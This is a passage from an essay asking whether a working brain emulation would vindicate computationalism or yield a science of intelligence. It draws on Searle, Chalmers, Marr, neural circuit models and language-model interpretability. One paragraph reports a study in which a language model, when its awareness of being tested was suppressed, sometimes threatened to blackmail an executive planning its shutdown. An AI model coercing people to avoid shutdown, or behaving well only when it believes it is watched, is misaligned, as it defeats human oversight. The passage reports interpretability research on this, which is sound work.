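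| Digital emulation that models individual molecules | People who think that no computer can reproduce what brain chemistry does | The behavior does not depend on living tissue |
| Digital emulation with simple model neurons | Also people who think that the details of the chemistry matter | The behavior does not depend on most of the chemistry either |

McDermott's claim is too strong if he meant it to cover the digital cases. A digital translator would be very strong evidence against Proudfoot and Copeland's chemical swamp, at least as an account of what in the brain produces her behavior. The cruder the model, the stronger the evidence for computationalism, since a model of every molecule might work only because it had reproduced the chemistry.

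A working digital copy would also give some support to the idea that a creature has a computational state. Its makers could save the emulation in the middle of a sentence, move the file to a different make of computer, and hear the emulation finish the sentence. The file would contain everything that determined what the emulation said next, in a form that does not depend on the hardware.

But this would still not prove that her brain computes. Rapaport distinguishes between whether human cognition is computable and whether it is computed. Forecasters can save a storm as a file of numbers and move it between machines, but this doesn't show that the storm was performing calculations. Similarly, the emulation would show that a computer can work out what the translator's brain does, but her brain might do it by some means other than computation.

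A critical account of whole brain emulation in The New Atlantis lists questions that the project has to answer at least implicitly, including what the mind's program is, what instructions it is written in, and which brain structure carries them out. A working copy would suggest that its makers had chosen a suitable structure, such as the neuron, and described its rules roughly correctly, but they would still be unable to state the program, if there is one.

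### Searle on simulated thinking

The philosopher John Searle thought that even a perfect digital copy might have no mind. In his 1999 review of Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* for The New York Review of Books, he assumed for the sake of argument that computers would do everything Kurzweil predicted, but argued that this was irrelevant to whether they would be conscious. In his view, a computer simulation of a brain is no more likely to be conscious than a perfect simulation of a stomach is to digest pizza. He used "simulation" broadly, so his objection also covers emulations.

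Searle supported this claim with a thought experiment. A man who can't play chess sits in a room with a rule book and receives slips of paper covered in symbols that mean nothing to him. He looks up each slip and passes out the symbols that the book prescribes. He doesn't know that the symbols stand for chess positions and moves, but the book is good enough that he wins. Searle concluded that the man does not understand chess, and that no computer understands it merely by running the same program. His target was Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by examining 200 million positions a second. The thought experiment was a chess version of his better-known Chinese Room, in which the man answers questions in Chinese.

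The same man could in principle run the translator's emulation by hand, though at one calculation a second he would need about 300 billion years to simulate one second of her life, on Kurzweil's figures for an upload. He would not understand the languages she knows, but it is unclear why he should, since none of her neurons understands them either. Defenders of computationalism usually reply that the understanding would belong to the whole system, of which the man is only a part. Searle's complaint that nothing like Kasparov's thinking went on inside Deep Blue is also harder to make about an emulation, because an emulation reproduces the causes of the original's behavior.

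The comparison with digestion works only if thinking resembles digestion in the relevant way. A simulated stomach doesn't break down the pizza, but a computer can really do some other things. Rapaport points out that a computer that carries out the steps of addition really adds, and one that writes a piece in the style of Bach really writes music, whether or not the piece is good. Likewise, an emulation that translates a contract produces a real translation. Searle's objection therefore makes little difference to anyone who only wants a machine that does what people do. It matters to those who also want to know whether the machine has a mind, but to use the comparison there, Searle has to assume that thinking is like digestion in this respect, which is what he needed to prove.

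Searle did not rule out conscious machines. He admitted that he could not prove a computer is not conscious, any more than he could prove that his chair is not. He called the brain a biological machine and saw no objection in principle to an artificial one that produced consciousness with a different chemistry. Such a machine would have to reproduce the brain's causal powers, meaning whatever neurons do to cause consciousness. He thought its builders would first have to find out how the brain does this, as the makers of artificial hearts had learned how hearts pump. If they succeeded, their artificial mind would not support computationalism.

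In his review, Searle also objected to the idea that a creature has a computational state at all. He held that computation is "in the eye of the beholder." A circuit has voltages, and on his view it adds two and two only because people choose to read those voltages as numbers. If he was right, there is no fact about which computational state the translator is in, so that state can't determine what she thinks.

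In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, Chalmers proposed that a physical system implements a computation when its causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure. For example, a traffic light might turn red one minute after a pedestrian presses a button and otherwise stay green. Someone could match that sequence by labeling a rock "green" at noon and "red" a minute later, but the rock would lack the causal structure because it has no button that affects whether it turns "red". By this standard, a brain emulation has the required structure, because changing one stored synapse changes how the modeled cells downstream behave.

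This makes computation less arbitrary than Searle claimed, but it does not show that computation is enough for a mind. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers uses the term "computational sufficiency" for the further claim that there is a class of abstract machines such that anything implementing one of them has a mind. He says the ambitions of AI rest on this claim. It is close to the part of McDermott's definition that behavior can't establish, and Chalmers defends it with a different kind of argument.

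### Replacing neurons one at a time

Kurzweil had made a similar argument. According to Searle, Kurzweil pointed out that cochlear implants already do the work of parts of the auditory system, and asked what would stop surgeons from gradually replacing the whole brain. Searle replied that Kurzweil had changed the subject. An implant sends real signals to real nerves, so its success does not show that computation alone is enough.

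Chalmers makes the argument more carefully in *Mind Uploading* (2014). Surgeons replace one of the translator's neurons with a chip that responds to every input exactly as the neuron did. The neighboring cells receive the same signals as before, so she behaves as before. The surgeons continue until no neurons are left. If she was conscious at the start, her consciousness either vanished at some particular replacement, faded gradually, or is still there.

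A sudden disappearance would mean that a single neuron, out of some 86 billion, made the difference between a full inner life and none. If her consciousness faded instead, the translator would smell coffee halfway through and sincerely say that it was as strong as ever, while having only a faint trace of the experience. She would reason perfectly well yet be badly wrong about her own mind, with no way to find out. Chalmers considers it much more plausible that her consciousness stays. This conclusion fits functionalism, the view that a mental state depends on its causes and effects, regardless of the material that produces it.

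The argument is strongest against someone who thinks that neurons are special because they are alive. It is less decisive against Searle, who could say that a head full of chips has the right causal powers but a program calculating what the chips would do does not. Chalmers needs his account of implementation to get from the chips to the program. The case against fading also relies partly on what seems plausible. People can be badly wrong about their own experience. Some patients with damage to the visual cortex are blind but insist that they can see. Chalmers's defenders can answer that these patients' reasoning is also impaired, while the translator's is assumed to be intact. But nobody has met a person with half their neurons replaced by chips, so it is hard to know how much confidence the intuition deserves.

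The argument's soundness does not depend on anyone building a copy. A working emulation would make it more credible that artificial parts can do everything neurons do, which is the argument's starting assumption. The rest of the argument is philosophical, and the emulation's behavior would not add to it. So McDermott is right about the part of computationalism that concerns mental states, even if Chalmers is right that this part is true.

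Philosophers and scientists still disagree about whether a machine could be conscious. McClelland (2024), in *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness*, describes a debate between biological views, which are skeptical, and functional views, which are sympathetic. He argues that both sides overestimate how much the evidence supports their view and that only agnosticism is justified. Butlin (2026), in *Consciousness and AI*, notes that people often see consciousness as the mark of true intelligence. Anyone who makes consciousness part of the goal of AI and accepts McClelland's argument could have a working emulation of the translator and not know whether they had succeeded.

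### AI as the study of cognition

Rapaport defines AI as "the computational study of cognition," where cognition includes perception, language, memory, planning and emotion as well as reasoning. He borrows three goals for AI from his colleague Stuart Shapiro. Engineers want to extend what computers can do, by any method that works. Computational psychologists write programs as theories of how people think. The third goal, which Rapaport calls computational philosophy, is to find out whether cognition is computable, in people or in anything else. He is concerned with this goal, and says that AI will succeed to the extent that it shows "that (and how)" all aspects of cognition are computable.

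A digital copy would be strong evidence that cognition is computable. Rapaport counts an aspect of cognition as computable if someone can write a program whose inputs and outputs match a person's, and the emulation's would match the translator's in everything she does. His test doesn't require an answer to Searle's question, because it compares only inputs and outputs.

A working copy would do very little to show how cognition works. Rapaport defines an algorithm as a finite procedure for accomplishing some goal, with steps that whoever or whatever carries them out can follow without ambiguity. The goal of the emulation's steps is to calculate the next state of each neuron. Rapaport regards the electrochemistry of neurons as how the brain implements cognition, not as part of cognition itself. So the makers would have an algorithm for the implementation, but he wants an algorithm for understanding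 a sentence or recognizing a face. The emulation may contain one somewhere, as the collector's chess program contained an evaluation function, but making the copy would not mean they had written that algorithm down.

In a 1990 passage that Rapaport quotes, the philosopher Donald Davidson worried that someone might reproduce the circuitry of a person's nervous system in a digital computer by a method requiring "no insight into how or why" the result had thoughts. Rapaport puts the black boxes of modern machine learning in the same category. He also points out that having children has always been a reliable way to create intelligent beings without understanding them.

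Chalmers separates the two issues similarly. Besides computational sufficiency, he defends computational explanation, the thesis that computation provides a general framework for explaining thought and behavior. A working copy could make people more confident that some computation is enough to produce intelligent behavior, but still not explain any particular thought.

Alan Turing predicted in 1950 that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. Rapaport compares this with the word "fly," which people now use for airplanes as readily as for birds. But he adds that theories of flight also changed, and aerodynamics now covers both flapping and fixed wings. The translator's emulation might well change how people talk, since her sister would find it hard to keep denying that it thinks. But it would not provide a theory that covers minds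 of very different designs, as aerodynamics does for wings.

On Rapaport's view, AI could also succeed without producing a machine. Mathematicians know that a perfect way to play chess exists, and that in principle they could find it by tracing every possible game to its end. No computer will ever do this, because the full tree of games would need more space and time than the universe has. Cognition might likewise have a complete theory that nobody can run at full scale. Kurzweil would then have to say that AI had failed, since no machine had passed his test, while Rapaport would say that it had succeeded.

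## Whether full access to a running system explains it

Goertzel expected that once researchers had uploaded brains to study, they would arrive at a science of intelligence "within years or at most decades." Researchers can't test this directly because nobody has copied a human brain, but they have spent years trying to explain other systems that they can run, record completely and alter at will.

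### Marr's three levels

The neuroscientist David Marr, with Tomaso Poggio, distinguished three levels of understanding a system that processes information. The computational level concerns what the system computes and why, the algorithmic level concerns the procedure it follows, and the implementation level concerns the physical parts that carry out the procedure. The table applies these levels to the collector's old chess program and to the emulation of the translator.

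| Level | What the collector knows about the chess program | What the makers know about the emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | It finds moves that win games | The translator turns sentences in one language into another, but the job of most of her brain regions is uncertain |
| Algorithmic | Almost nothing, though the program contains a search and an evaluation function | Almost nothing |
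| Implementation | Every byte, and what the processor does with it | Every modeled neuron and synapse, and the rules for how they behave |

A copy supplies the implementation level, in whatever detail its makers chose. A theory of intelligence mostly concerns the other two levels, what a mind should compute and how, because someone who knows these can build a different mind from other parts. Goertzel's expectation therefore depends on whether researchers can infer those two levels from complete knowledge of the parts.

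### A chip with every transistor visible

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried to work upward in this way on a system that engineers already understand at every level. They studied the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64, as a neuroscientist would study a laboratory animal. Another team had dissolved the chip's casing in hot sulfuric acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope, and traced the connections among its 3,510 transistors, which are tiny switches. A simulation based on this map could run old video games, and it produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data a second on the state of every transistor and wire.

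Students of electrical engineering learn how such a chip works. It reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out on numbers in small stores called registers, and then reads the next instruction. One register, the accumulator, holds the results of arithmetic. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the standard methods of neuroscience would lead to anything like this description.

They treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as three behaviors, and simulated ten seconds of each. Nobody played, because the simulation was too slow and did not include the hardware for a joystick. They then disabled the transistors one at a time, by holding each permanently on, and checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each game. Disabling any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 were necessary for two games and 186 for only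 one, while 1,565 made no difference. (These published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.)

A neuroscientist who found 186 brain cells like this might conclude that some of them were *Donkey Kong* cells. That conclusion would be wrong for the chip, because its transistors perform simple operations, such as adding two binary digits, and one game may happen to need an operation at startup that another does not.

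The other methods also found real patterns.

| Method | What it found | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Groups that store the chip's state, invert signals or control registers | How the groups work together to carry out an instruction |
| Comparing each transistor's activity with the screen | A few transistors whose activity closely followed the brightness of the last pixel drawn | The five examples shown had no direct role in setting that brightness |
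| Measuring correlations among 64 transistors | Weak correlations between pairs but strong coordination across the group, as in brains | What the transistors were computing |
| Averaging activity over areas of the chip | Rhythms that resemble those in brain recordings | The rhythms were by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether one area's past activity helps to predict another's | Registers affect the accumulator, which is correct | In *Pitfall*, the effect of the accumulator on the registers |
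| Summarizing all the transistors with six signals | Signals that tracked the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory | The hierarchy that runs from transistors through adders to instructions |

Many of these results looked surprisingly like results from real brains. That should worry neuroscientists, because the results did not explain how the chip works. Jonas and Kording had complete data and could alter any part of the chip, yet they learned less about how it computes than a student does from a course on it.

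Jonas and Kording acknowledge that the brain differs from a microprocessor. Neurons are noisy, there are many kinds of them, and each typically has several orders of magnitude more inputs than a transistor, all of which should make the chip easier to explain. Other differences could make the chip harder to explain. The regions of a large mammalian brain are far more specialized than anything in the processor, so damage to one of them may reveal more about its function.

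The chip also differs from a brain in a way that makes the lesion result less damaging to Goertzel. It can run any program, and the instructions for *Donkey Kong* are stored in memory outside it, so nobody could have found the game by studying its transistors. The translator's knowledge of languages is presumably in her brain, where an experimenter could at least hope to find it.

Jonas and Kording also ran the standard methods without following up on what they found. They could, for example, have designed a new experiment around the clock signal. They write that they would have learned much more from disabling transistors if they had controlled which instructions the chip was executing, and that they could have looked for an adder if they had known that chips contain adders. An emulation would provide much of this control, since researchers could restore a saved state and repeat a single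 task. Finding a task that uses only one of the translator's abilities would be harder, because even reading a word aloud takes vision, attention and speech.

The study is therefore good evidence that standard methods do not explain a system even when researchers have complete data, but much weaker evidence that researchers would fail if they had years to invent better methods. Jonas and Kording themselves blame the current methods and suggest testing new ones on the chip.

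### What remains unexplained in the worm

The roundworm *C. elegans* should be the easiest animal to explain, because it has only 302 neurons and their wiring has long been known. Zanichelli and colleagues say that models based on that wiring, connected to simulated bodies, now reproduce specific worm behaviors, but that the general problem of inferring what a nervous system does from its structure is unsolved. In 2026, *The digital sphinx* warned that realistic behavior in a model may explain nothing about the animal.

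Biologists can explain particular worm behaviors but can't derive what the worm will do from its wiring diagram. Research on worms and on the small network of neurons that controls a crustacean's stomach suggests that wiring limits which mechanisms a circuit could be using but doesn't determine which one it uses.

The worm is only a partial test of Goertzel's idea, because nobody has built a faithful emulation of it. His defenders can argue that biologists have been trying to explain the worm from an incomplete description. Zanichelli and colleagues report proposals to complete that description by using light to switch the worm's neurons on and off systematically, until researchers know how each one responds to its inputs.

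If that works, researchers could give Goertzel's method a fair trial with modest computing resources. An emulated worm has so few neurons that they could silence every pair (45,451) and every set of three (about 4.5 million). At a minute a run, one computer could test all the pairs in a month and all the sets of three in less than nine years. A hundred computers could finish both in about a month. If researchers still could not explain how the worm chooses where to go, they would have little reason to expect a human emulation to yield an explanation within decades.

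### A fly model that predicted experiments

The best evidence for Goertzel's method comes from the fruit fly. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, built the brain model that Eon later connected to a virtual body. They used the model, which has roughly 127,000 neurons, to predict the results of experiments on living flies.

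Each model neuron has a voltage v, which follows a simple equation:

rate of change of v = (g − (v − v_rest)) / T

Here v_rest is the voltage of a neuron at rest, −52 millivolts, and T determines how quickly v returns to it. The quantity g is the input from other neurons. When one neuron fires, it changes g in each neuron it connects to, by an amount proportional to the number of synapses between them. The change is positive if the connection excites and negative if it inhibits, and it fades within a few hundredths of a second. A neuron fires when its voltage reaches −45 millivolts, and then returns to rest. Shiu and colleagues chose only one number themselves, the strength of a single synapse, and took the rest from earlier research. They did not train the model on any behavior.

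When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the tube it feeds with. When Shiu and colleagues switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, a motor neuron called MN9, which lifts the largest part of the proboscis, fired in every simulation. When they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, MN9 fired in only one of 100 simulations, so the result depended on the fly's actual wiring.

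They then tested the model on 106 types of neuron in the living fly, using light to activate each type and watching whether the proboscis moved. The model had predicted that 11 types would move it, and 10 of them did. It had predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 of them did. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 percent. But someone who guessed that no type would move the proboscis would have been right about 92, or 87 percent.

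Of the 164 predictions the researchers could test, 91 percent agreed with experiment. Without the 106 types, for which the correct answer was mostly "no," agreement was 84 percent. That is still impressive for a model with one adjustable number, especially because some predictions were surprising. Earlier work had suggested that one group of taste neurons attracted flies to low concentrations of salt. The model predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding, though not when the fly tasted very strong sugar, and experiments confirmed both predictions.

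Running the model also helped explain its predictions. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae connect directly to a neuron that triggers grooming, through 103 and 78 synapses. In the model, only the first group strongly activated this neuron, and Shiu and colleagues found the same in living flies, although someone reading the connectome might expect both groups to activate it. They then searched the connectome and found three neurons, probably inhibitory, that the second group excites and that connect to the same target. When they silenced these three in the model, the second group could activate the target. Nobody had yet tried silencing them in a living fly, but Goertzel hoped for this kind of discovery, in which researchers use a running model to find a mechanism they had not deliberately put into it.

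One informative error was the model's failure to predict that a type of neuron called Phantom would make the proboscis extend. Phantom inhibits another inhibitory neuron, which probably lets a third neuron fire. But the model's neurons are silent until something excites them, so inhibiting a silent one has no effect. The model also ignores the shapes of neurons, direct electrical links between them, hunger and other internal states, and signaling molecules that spread beyond individual synapses. Shiu and colleagues expect it to do badly wherever these matter, and they do not trust its absolute firing rates.

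Feeding and grooming were also favorable cases. Biologists already knew what these circuits were for, which neurons received the signals, and which produced the movement. They supplied the computational level themselves, and the model helped them fill in the path between input and output. In the model, 47 of the many neurons that responded to sugar could trigger MN9 when activated, and silencing 14 of those also affected MN9. Nothing so far suggests that translating a contract depends on a path this short. Because the model's synapses never change, experiments on it also can't explain how a fly learns.

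### Networks with every weight readable

Trained neural networks offer a closer test of Goertzel's idea, because they have learned abilities that nobody programmed and researchers have complete access to them. Researchers can read and change every weight (the strength of a connection between two units) and every activation (how strongly a unit responds at a given moment). *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that researchers can also measure and replicate a language model's whole training history, which they can't do for a brain. It still describes interpretability research as "pre-paradigmatic," meaning that the field has many interesting results but little agreement on a framework for them.

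Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by Anthropic. A single artificial neuron in such a model usually takes part in many unrelated tasks, so its activity is hard to interpret. The researchers therefore trained a replacement model that imitates the original using 30 million "features," each of which is rarely active and often corresponds to a recognizable concept. For a given prompt, they traced which features influenced which others and drew these influences as a graph. They checked the graph by suppressing or swapping features in the original model.

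In one test, researchers asked a language model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In their graph of the model's computation, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer, Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered Sacramento. It had evidently used the state as an intermediate step, although the graph also showed a shortcut directly from Dallas to Austin. In another test, the model wrote a couplet ending in "rabbit," and the feature for that word became active before the model began the second line. The researchers found this kind of planning in about half of the poems they examined.

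These explanations are at Marr's algorithmic level, which the methods applied to the microprocessor did not reach. But Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they say that even then they captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms. The replacement model reproduces the original imperfectly, and they could not interpret the difference. It also takes as given which earlier words the original uses at each step, without explaining how the original selects them. The researchers themselves judged which graphs were satisfying and chose how to group the features, so another team might find a different share satisfying.

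A year later, several of the same researchers looked for mechanisms that a model uses across many tasks. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a method called the Jacobian lens. A language model processes each word in a series of layers, and the lens estimates which words the activity in a given layer would make the model more likely to produce, at that point or later. For each layer it uses

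J = average of ∂(final state) / ∂(state at that layer)

The derivative measures how much a small change at that layer alters the state at the end of the model. Averaging it over a thousand texts removes effects peculiar to one text. Multiplying a layer's state by this average, J, and then applying the model's usual step for choosing a word gives a ranked list of words. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the collection of patterns that the lens finds.

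Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that when a model was asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" appeared in its J-space, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. Replacing it with "ant" changed the answer from eight to six. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency, which suggests that all four drew on one representation.

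The J-space contains only a few dozen concepts at any moment and makes up under 10 percent of the model's internal activity. When the researchers removed its contents, the model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its success at multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero. This lesion experiment produced a much more useful result than those on the microprocessor because the researchers compared many tasks and could replace one concept with another and predict the new answer. Jonas and Kording could only break a transistor and see whether the game still started.

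The method can also correct a mistaken explanation of behavior. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could have blackmailed an executive who planned to shut it down, but it never did. The words "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-space before the model wrote anything, and when the researchers suppressed patterns of this kind, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Some of its good behavior may therefore have depended on recognizing the test, though someone reading only its answers might have concluded that its training had made it safe.

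The lens has large gaps. In its basic form, it finds only concepts that match a single item in the model's vocabulary, usually a short word or part of one. Its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Gurnee and colleagues think it captures the underlying structure only approximately. It also reveals little about the other nine-tenths of the model's activity, which is enough to produce fluent prose. Even in the spider example, the lens identifies the concept the model used without showing how the later layers got from it to the number eight.

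### Learning rules instead of weights

*What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) suggests that people who examine a network's weights may be looking in the wrong place. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognize objects. After training, its knowledge is spread over millions of weights, and nobody can say in any useful way how it tells a cat from a dog. But engineers do understand the code, which specifies an objective (what training rewards), an architecture (how the units are arranged) and a learning rule (how the weights change). This understanding lets them build useful variants. Someone with only the finished weights and architecture could do little with the network beyond the task it already performs.

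They support this with an argument about compression. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but a player needs only three rules never to lose. Go has no known set of rules that is both short and strong. Most of what people know is more like Go, because the world is full of facts that do not follow from one another. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, but no one could work this out from a general principle. A short description of a finished brain would have to leave out most of this knowledge, so a model built from that description would not perform as the brain does.

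If Lillicrap and Kording are right, an emulation of an adult brain is a poor place to look for a theory of intelligence, because it corresponds to a trained network's finished weights. They would rather study how brains develop and learn, partly because the genome limits how complicated the inherited rules can be. This resembles Kurzweil's argument from the size of the genome, but they apply it only to the principles by which a brain learns, and they warn that nobody knows how much information the non-coding parts convey.

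Goertzel could answer that researchers can watch an emulation learn. They could save the translator's emulation, teach it ten words of Finnish, and compare every synapse before and after. But an emulation can form new memories only if its makers have included the rules by which synapses change, so they would have to know those rules before running it. They could still learn how those rules, operating at a hundred trillion synapses, together produce language learning, and what in the brain serves as an objective.

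The results from language models also suggest that the recipe isn't enough. Anthropic's engineers knew the objective, architecture and learning rule of their models in full, but they had to look inside to discover that the models chose rhymes in advance and had developed a J-space. Gurnee and colleagues then used such findings to train a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behavior improved even when nobody interrupted, and removing the concepts that this training had put into the J-space largely reversed the improvement. In 2019 Lillicrap and Kording wrote that studying trained networks was far from giving engineers enough understanding to improve the networks' performance. The newer result concerns a model's conduct and not its intelligence, but it shows that examining a finished network can lead to a new way of training one.

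The argument about compression does not rule out a partial explanation either. The way a model uses one representation of France to answer four kinds of question may have a short summary, even if the facts about France do not. There is also some evidence that networks compress what they learn. In a phenomenon called grokking, a network at first seems only to memorize its examples, then abruptly begins to handle new ones. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, its internal complexity usually falls at the same time, as if it had replaced the memorized examples with something more compact.

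### How closely a network resembles a copied brain

A language model resembles a copied brain in the respects that matter most to Goertzel's method. Experience shaped its abilities, nobody designed its mechanisms, and researchers can stop it, alter it and run it again from the same point. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) recommends studying artificial networks for this reason, to find out what it would mean to understand a complex circuit whose wiring, learning rule and training are all known. But it says that explanations of artificial networks are unlikely to carry over directly to brains, which are much more complex.

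In most ways the network should be easier to explain than a brain. It has only a few kinds of simple unit, and its makers know exactly what they trained it to do. Each step of its processing runs through the layers in one direction, whereas signals in a brain loop back continually. Lillicrap and Kording had no doubt that an image-recognition network would be far easier to explain than a human brain, though they allowed that brains might have features that help, such as more clearly separated parts. Neuroscientists would also start with more than a century of work on what brain regions do. They could ask an emulation what it was thinking about, although people often misreport their own reasons.

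The history of interpretability is therefore a reasonable guide to how long Goertzel's science might take, and probably an optimistic one. Jonas and Kording cite work from 2014 on visualizing what image-recognition networks respond to. Twelve years later, researchers can explain how a language model produces some of its answers, and have found a mechanism that its multi-step reasoning depends on. They don't yet understand which features make the model intelligent well enough to design a different one from that knowledge. Based on this record, "years" looks far too short. "Decades" is still possible, especially since AI systems now do some of the research, but nobody has measured how much of a language model remains to be explained, so a date can't be estimated from the progress so far.

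## Whether a copied mind can be improved without a theory of intelligence

If a science of intelligence may be decades away, even for someone with an emulation to study, defenders of the singularity have good reason to ask whether they can do without one. The translator's emulation is as capable as she is. For Kurzweil's forecast to come true by this route, someone has to make the emulation much more capable, and his critics held that nobody can do this without first knowing what makes her intelligent.

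### McDermott's circle and Goertzel's chain

McDermott thought Kurzweil's account of this last step was circular. In Kurzweil's account, machines become superhuman by redesigning themselves. But people have not managed to design a superhuman mind, so McDermott argued that a machine that could do it must already be better than people at designing minds.

If there were principles so general that any mind that grasped them could keep gaining insight without limit, a human-level machine might need only to find them. McDermott doubted that such principles exist.

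In *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity*, Goertzel replied that improving a copied mind does not require a theory of intelligence. He imagined a chain of minds in which each knows enough to build one slightly better than itself. The first mind could not design or even understand the hundredth, but it only has to build the second. Goertzel compared this to the scientific community, which keeps making discoveries although no scientist has a principle that yields them all. Newton could not have designed a laser, but later physicists could because each generation built on the work of the last.

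People often make things that outdo them. Deep Blue's programmers, for example, built a machine that beat Kasparov at chess. A human-level machine would therefore not have to exceed us before it could build something that does, which answers the charge of circularity.

But Goertzel's reply shows only that such a chain is possible. He assumes that a human-level mind can make the first improvement and that each later mind can make another of useful size. The history of science supports neither assumption very well. Physicists today know far more than Newton did, but they have much the same kind of brain. Physicists accumulated knowledge and instruments, and their numbers grew. So the analogy with science is good evidence that a community of ordinary minds can keep advancing, but much weaker evidence that minds can keep building better minds.

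Chalmers recounts a parody that challenges the same two assumptions. A teacher in an audience at Berkeley pointed out that teachers also teach teachers. A teacher better than any now alive could therefore train one better still, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. People have been training teachers for thousands of years without one. Chalmers suggested that nobody may know how to produce the first superteacher, and that a teacher who is 10 percent better need not have pupils who teach 10 percent better, because the brain's capacity may limit them. The same limit may apply to an emulation, which has the same capacity as its original until somebody changes it.

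### From AI to AI+ to AI++

In a 2010 article, Chalmers set out the argument for an intelligence explosion and showed where it depends on each assumption. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

| Premise | When | Main support |
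|---|---|---|
| There will be AI | Within centuries | Engineers could emulate a brain, and evolution has already produced intelligence without foresight |
| If there is AI, there will be AI+ | Within decades of AI | An extendible method will produce the AI, or lead to one that can |
| If there is AI+, there will be AI++ | Within decades of AI+ | More intelligent systems are proportionately better at designing intelligent systems |

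Each premise holds only if nothing such as a war or a decision to stop intervenes. Chalmers also allows much more time than Kurzweil does, so Chalmers could be right even if nothing he predicts has happened by 2045.

A method is extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Human reproduction already produces human-level intelligence, but Chalmers observed that having better sex does not produce more intelligent babies. He thought brain emulation was not obviously extendible either, because beyond a certain point a better emulation is no more intelligent.

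Suppose the first emulation of the translator loses track of long sentences. A sharper scan fixes this, and the next one restores her feel for puns. Once the emulation translates as well as she does, better scanners can't improve it further.

The trend Kurzweil cites in brain scanning therefore cannot support his argument beyond human-level intelligence, however long it continues. Chalmers concluded that emulation would have to be combined with some other method to reach AI+, though he expected emulations to help greatly in finding one. He also considered improving living brains with drugs, surgery, genetic changes or implants, which is close to the merger Kurzweil now predicts. He suspected that this would be at best a first stage, because biological tissue is slow and the brain's architecture may also impose limits.

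The step from AI+ to AI++ depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every mind in Goertzel's chain is 10 percent more intelligent than its maker, the forty-ninth will be more than a hundred times as intelligent as the person who started the chain. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10 percent to 5 and then 2.5, no mind will ever be more than about 21 percent more intelligent than that person, however long the chain continues.

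McDermott made this objection in a commentary on Chalmers's article. Chalmers answered that his argument defines each new mind as better than its maker by at least a fixed amount, which rules out gains that shrink toward zero. That is correct, but it leaves open whether real minds could keep improving by that much. Chalmers agreed that this was the important question and was disappointed that no commentator had examined it. His evidence was that small differences between people can have large effects. For example, Alan Turing helped invent the computer, while an average person designs nothing of comparable importance. But Turing also differed from the average person in training, colleagues and luck, and one man's career is weak evidence of what the fortieth mind in a chain could do.

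By then McDermott and Chalmers were closer than the dispute suggests. According to Chalmers, McDermott was willing to grant that there could be hundreds of machines more intelligent than any human, and thought it would be surprising if the minimum intelligence needed to support a civilization were also the maximum possible. But he still saw little reason to believe in AI++.

### Faster hardware and more copies

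Someone with a working emulation could improve it in several ways without knowing why it is intelligent. The easiest is to run it on a faster computer. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom called a system that can do everything a human mind can do, only much faster, a speed superintelligence. He distinguished this from a collective superintelligence, in which many lesser minds together far outperform any existing mind or organization, and from a mind whose thinking is better in quality. He thought any of the three could eventually create the others.

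In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson imagines an economy of emulated minds. He expected a typical emulation to run about a thousand times as fast as a person, and most emulations to be copies of a small number of unusually productive people. The economy in his scenario grows mainly by having a great many fast workers, and makes little use of redesigned minds.

At 1,000 times human speed, an emulated researcher would get through a year of thinking in under nine hours. But researchers also wait for cells to grow, for machine parts to arrive and for long calculations to finish, and faster thinking does not shorten these. If w is the share of the original time spent waiting and s is how many times faster the thinking becomes, then

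overall speed-up = 1 / (w + (1 − w) / s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The table gives some results, including one for Kurzweil's suggestion that a brain running on electronic circuits would think a million times faster.

| Share of time spent waiting | Thinking 10 times faster | 1,000 times faster | 1,000,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 percent | 8.5 | 48 | 50 |
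| 20 percent | 3.6 | 5 | 5 |
| 50 percent | 1.8 | 2 | 2 |

A researcher who spends a fifth of her time waiting can therefore never work more than five times as fast. Emulations with plenty of time to think could reduce that share by choosing better experiments or running many at once. The share also varies greatly between subjects. A mathematician hardly has to wait, while someone testing whether a drug extends life has to wait for people to grow old.

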